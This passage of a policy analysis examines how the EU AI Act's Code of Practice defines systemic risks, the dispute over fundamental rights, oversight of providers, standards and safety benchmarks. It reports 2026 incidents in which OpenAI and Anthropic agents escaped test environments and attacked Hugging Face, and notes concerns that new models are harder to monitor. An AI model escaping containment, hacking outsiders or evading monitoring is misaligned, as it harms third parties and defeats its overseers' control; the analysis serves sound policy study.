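The draft drew criticism for being both too broad and too narrow. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) argued that it favoured remote dangers over likely ones, such as a worldwide outage caused by faulty AI-written code. The company called loss of control speculative, and said that automated research at most increases other risks and is not a risk in itself. It also suspected that the drafters had chosen risks that large developers were already willing to discuss.

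The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) wanted a broader entry on discrimination than the draft's, which covered only discrimination that was both "large-scale" and "illegal". CDT objected that the "large-scale" condition could lead providers to neglect small minorities, whom the right to non-discrimination is meant to protect. It also pointed out that it was unclear how discrimination law applied to these models.

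The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) distinguished "selected" systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration". Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) point out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that discrimination left the compulsory list only in the third draft.

| Version | Compulsory risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Six, including discrimination | A second, less strict category |
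| Second draft | Selected risks, still including discrimination | Additional risks for consideration |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | An optional list, including discrimination |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Providers must go through Measure 2.1, using a list of examples |

In the third draft, signatories could choose whether to consider the other risks. The final Code requires them to do so, although they can still conclude that a particular risk is not systemic. The drafters also added public mental health and the concentration of power to the examples, and replaced the stability of the financial system with economic security.

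The Code still mentions both of the risks that were removed from the compulsory list. It now lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, much as Hugging Face had suggested. It also lists discriminatory bias as a possible source, and includes non-discrimination among the examples that providers must draw on.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft provoked the strongest protests. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations wrote to Virkkunen to object that the Code had downgraded risks involving fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary considerations in an appendix.

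Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues argue that a systemic risk can result from the large-scale adoption of AI models, not only from a model's high-impact capabilities. Two of them took part in drafting the Code, and Caroli had helped to write the Act as a member of the European Parliament's staff. They cite a letter in which the Act's lead negotiators took the same view of systemic risk.

This argument is hard to reconcile with Article 3(65), under which a model's reach can show that a risk has a significant impact on the market, but not that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The negotiators may well have intended something broader, but a court would give more weight to the text they adopted than to what they wrote about it in 2025.

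Another argument for calling the risk systemic is that often only the developer can prevent the harm. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large set of training images, only because the set was open to outsiders. Most training data is not open, so often only the developer can check and clean it. This is a good reason to give developers a duty, but it applies equally to developers of less advanced models. It therefore supports a duty for all general-purpose models better than it supports calling the risk systemic.

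Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also see a conflict with international texts, including the G7's Hiroshima code, which covers bias and privacy, and the OECD's AI principles, which call for human rights safeguards. The EU has adopted the OECD principles, and so have 22 of its member states. These texts show that governments take such harms seriously, but they don't establish that the harms are specific to the most advanced models.

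CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes a similar case, noting that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 treats risks to privacy and the environment as systemic. It also complains that the draft left out the environment altogether. This complaint seems mistaken, since the optional list that Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues quote includes the environment.

The Code's drafters relied on the legal definition, especially its specificity condition. In a statement that Zacherl published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. On this view, the four specified risks belong on the compulsory list because they fit the definition best.

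The weapons and cyber risks support this view, because a more capable model can give an attacker more help. The case for loss of control looked weaker in 2024, when Hugging Face could fairly call the risk speculative. That became much harder to argue after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Manipulation remains the most debatable of the four risks. Hugging Face argued that it depends too much on context to evaluate properly in the model alone. People often object to treating discrimination as a model risk for the same reason.

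The drafters were probably right that discrimination fits the definition less well than biological weapons do. But the definition names fundamental rights, so risks to them should not all be ruled out in advance. The final Code rightly leaves the question open for each model. Its compulsory list also covers some rights, because its definition of harmful manipulation mentions fundamental rights and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics.

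In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS complains that private-sector interests took priority over civil society's requests for stronger protection of rights. The EU has since addressed one of the disputed harms directly by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images.

The Commission has also described the duties more broadly than the compulsory list. The European Commission's press statement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (August 2026) lists the four specified risks and "threats to fundamental rights" as examples of the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. A press statement can't add a fifth compulsory risk to the Code. But it would be difficult for the Commission to argue later that risks to rights fall outside the duties, and a provider that dismissed them without serious analysis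 might breach its duties.

### Who decides what is systemic

Carey and Palumbo object that the Act leaves too much of the concept of systemic risk to companies and officials. This objection has some merit under the Code, because for any risk outside the four, the provider decides whether it is systemic, chooses the criteria for accepting it, and judges whether the model meets them.

One reply is that the provider has to make the first assessment because it knows the most about the model. It has the training data, unreleased versions and records of how people use the model. Its judgement also isn't final. Before release, the provider must send the AI Office a report on the model and on how it assessed and mitigated systemic risks. The Code also requires independent evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators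 and found none.

These checks work only if officials can verify what companies tell them. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society organisations and several researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. The Code's chairs had similar concerns in 2025, when they recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. The Commission can also draw on the 60-member Scientific Panel.

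The public has less opportunity to check, because providers publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. An applicant rejected by a biased model might never learn that the developer had considered discrimination and decided it wasn't a systemic risk.

The AI Office also has a good deal of power, because signatories accept that the Code must be read in accordance with its guidance. It could greatly widen or narrow the list of systemic risks without a vote in Parliament. A more detailed definition in the Act would have prevented this, but it might soon have gone out of date. The experts changed the compulsory list between late 2024 and March 2025. It seems reasonable to leave the details to a document that is easier to revise than a law, as long as the AI Office publishes its reasons and the courts can review its decisions.

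### Questions about models that escaped from tests

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 raise a different problem, because it is unclear whether the Act applies to a model that is still in testing. Loss of control and cyber offence are both specified risks under the Code, so nobody has to argue about whether they are systemic.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission made its first general requests for information in August, then sent the two companies questions about the incidents in October. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are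 becoming harder to monitor.

Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* partly agreed. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

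This is a sensible way to cover incidents that have harmed outsiders, but the law would then apply only after containment had failed, when a risk assessment is less useful. The Code goes further because its signatories, including both companies, commit to assessing systemic risks during development. They also commit to sending an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

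Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act covers incidents during internal research.

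The incidents also matter for other developers, because Measure 2.1 requires signatories to consider serious incidents involving similar models. A developer of comparable agents can therefore no longer treat an escape from a test environment as theoretical.

### International approaches and harmonised standards

Article 56 requires codes of practice to take account of "international approaches". The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) interprets this to include standards and metrics from standards bodies and from AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The phrase therefore covers both technical standards and texts agreed between governments, which may be one reason people confuse the two.

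The final Code states that its drafters took international approaches into account when they chose the four specified risks. They didn't treat those approaches as binding, since bias and privacy are on the G7's list but not among the four. If the AI Office endorses a body such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes for this purpose, providers must also consider relevant information from it when they identify risks.

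Harmonised standards have a stronger legal effect than the Code. Under Article 40, if a provider of a general-purpose model follows a harmonised standard, it is presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues describe the Code as giving a similar presumption, but the Code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that keeps every commitment in the Code could therefore still have to defend its compliance to the AI Office.

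The third draft described the Code as a possible "bridge" until a harmonised standard exists, with updates expected to make the transition gradual. The final version adds that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics. For example, a company might use a recognised security standard to help show that it protects its model from theft. This would help the company follow the Code, but wouldn't give it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

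The Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC left out general-purpose models, so the draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, can't replace the Code. Model developers may still find some of the standard's methods useful.

A standard for systemic risk could adopt much of the Code's procedure, but it could not change the definition in Article 3(65), and so could not determine whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk. It would be most useful if it specified how to test a model, since the Code mostly refers to the state of the art instead of specifying methods.

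### What tests can measure

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) is a study of such tests by an outside expert, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It is based on the third draft of the Code and doesn't represent the Commission's position. The study distinguishes capability benchmarks, which measure what a model can do, from safety benchmarks, which measure whether the model behaves harmfully or helps people who want to do harm.

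Vanschoren mainly argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk. A model with modest general scores may still give effective help with cyberattacks, while a more capable one may refuse. Vanschoren therefore proposes using both capability and safety benchmarks to decide which models have systemic risk. This would assess the danger better, but the law limits how far the Commission could adopt this approach. A harmful model well behind the most advanced ones would still be hard to fit within the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), whatever its safety score.

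Safety benchmarks also have problems. One survey cited in the study covers 144 evaluations, many of which test only a narrow point or use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. In 2025 the tests were fairly mature for cybersecurity but at an early stage for manipulation and loss of control. One manipulation test has an AI try to persuade another AI to hand over money, which may reveal little about how well it would persuade a person. For loss of control, the study cites a measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own with 50 percent reliability. This measures autonomy, but an agent that can work alone for a day may still stop when told to.

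By contrast, existing benchmarks already covered social bias. The drafters removed a risk that researchers could at least partly test for and kept two that were hardly measurable. This counts against Carey's prediction that measurable risks would receive the most attention, at least for the compulsory list. Companies may still behave as Carey expects when they choose among the other risks.

Vanschoren recommends testing in two stages to limit costs. All general-purpose models would take relatively cheap capability tests and a first check for manipulation and loss of control. Only models above a certain level, or intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would go on to the expensive safety tests.

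The study also calls for common procedures, because results from different companies are hard to compare without them. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. A company that allows one attempt per test will report a success rate of about 10 percent. A company that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65 percent for the same model. The Code requires tests to be valid and reproducible, and to match the effort a real attacker would make, but it doesn't set the number of attempts.

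A technical standard could settle details like this one, but it would have to be kept up to date. Vanschoren suggests that expert groups maintain the benchmarks and that the authorities update them about every six months, far faster than European standards bodies usually work. The standard could set the rules for running and reporting tests, while the expert groups choose the tests.
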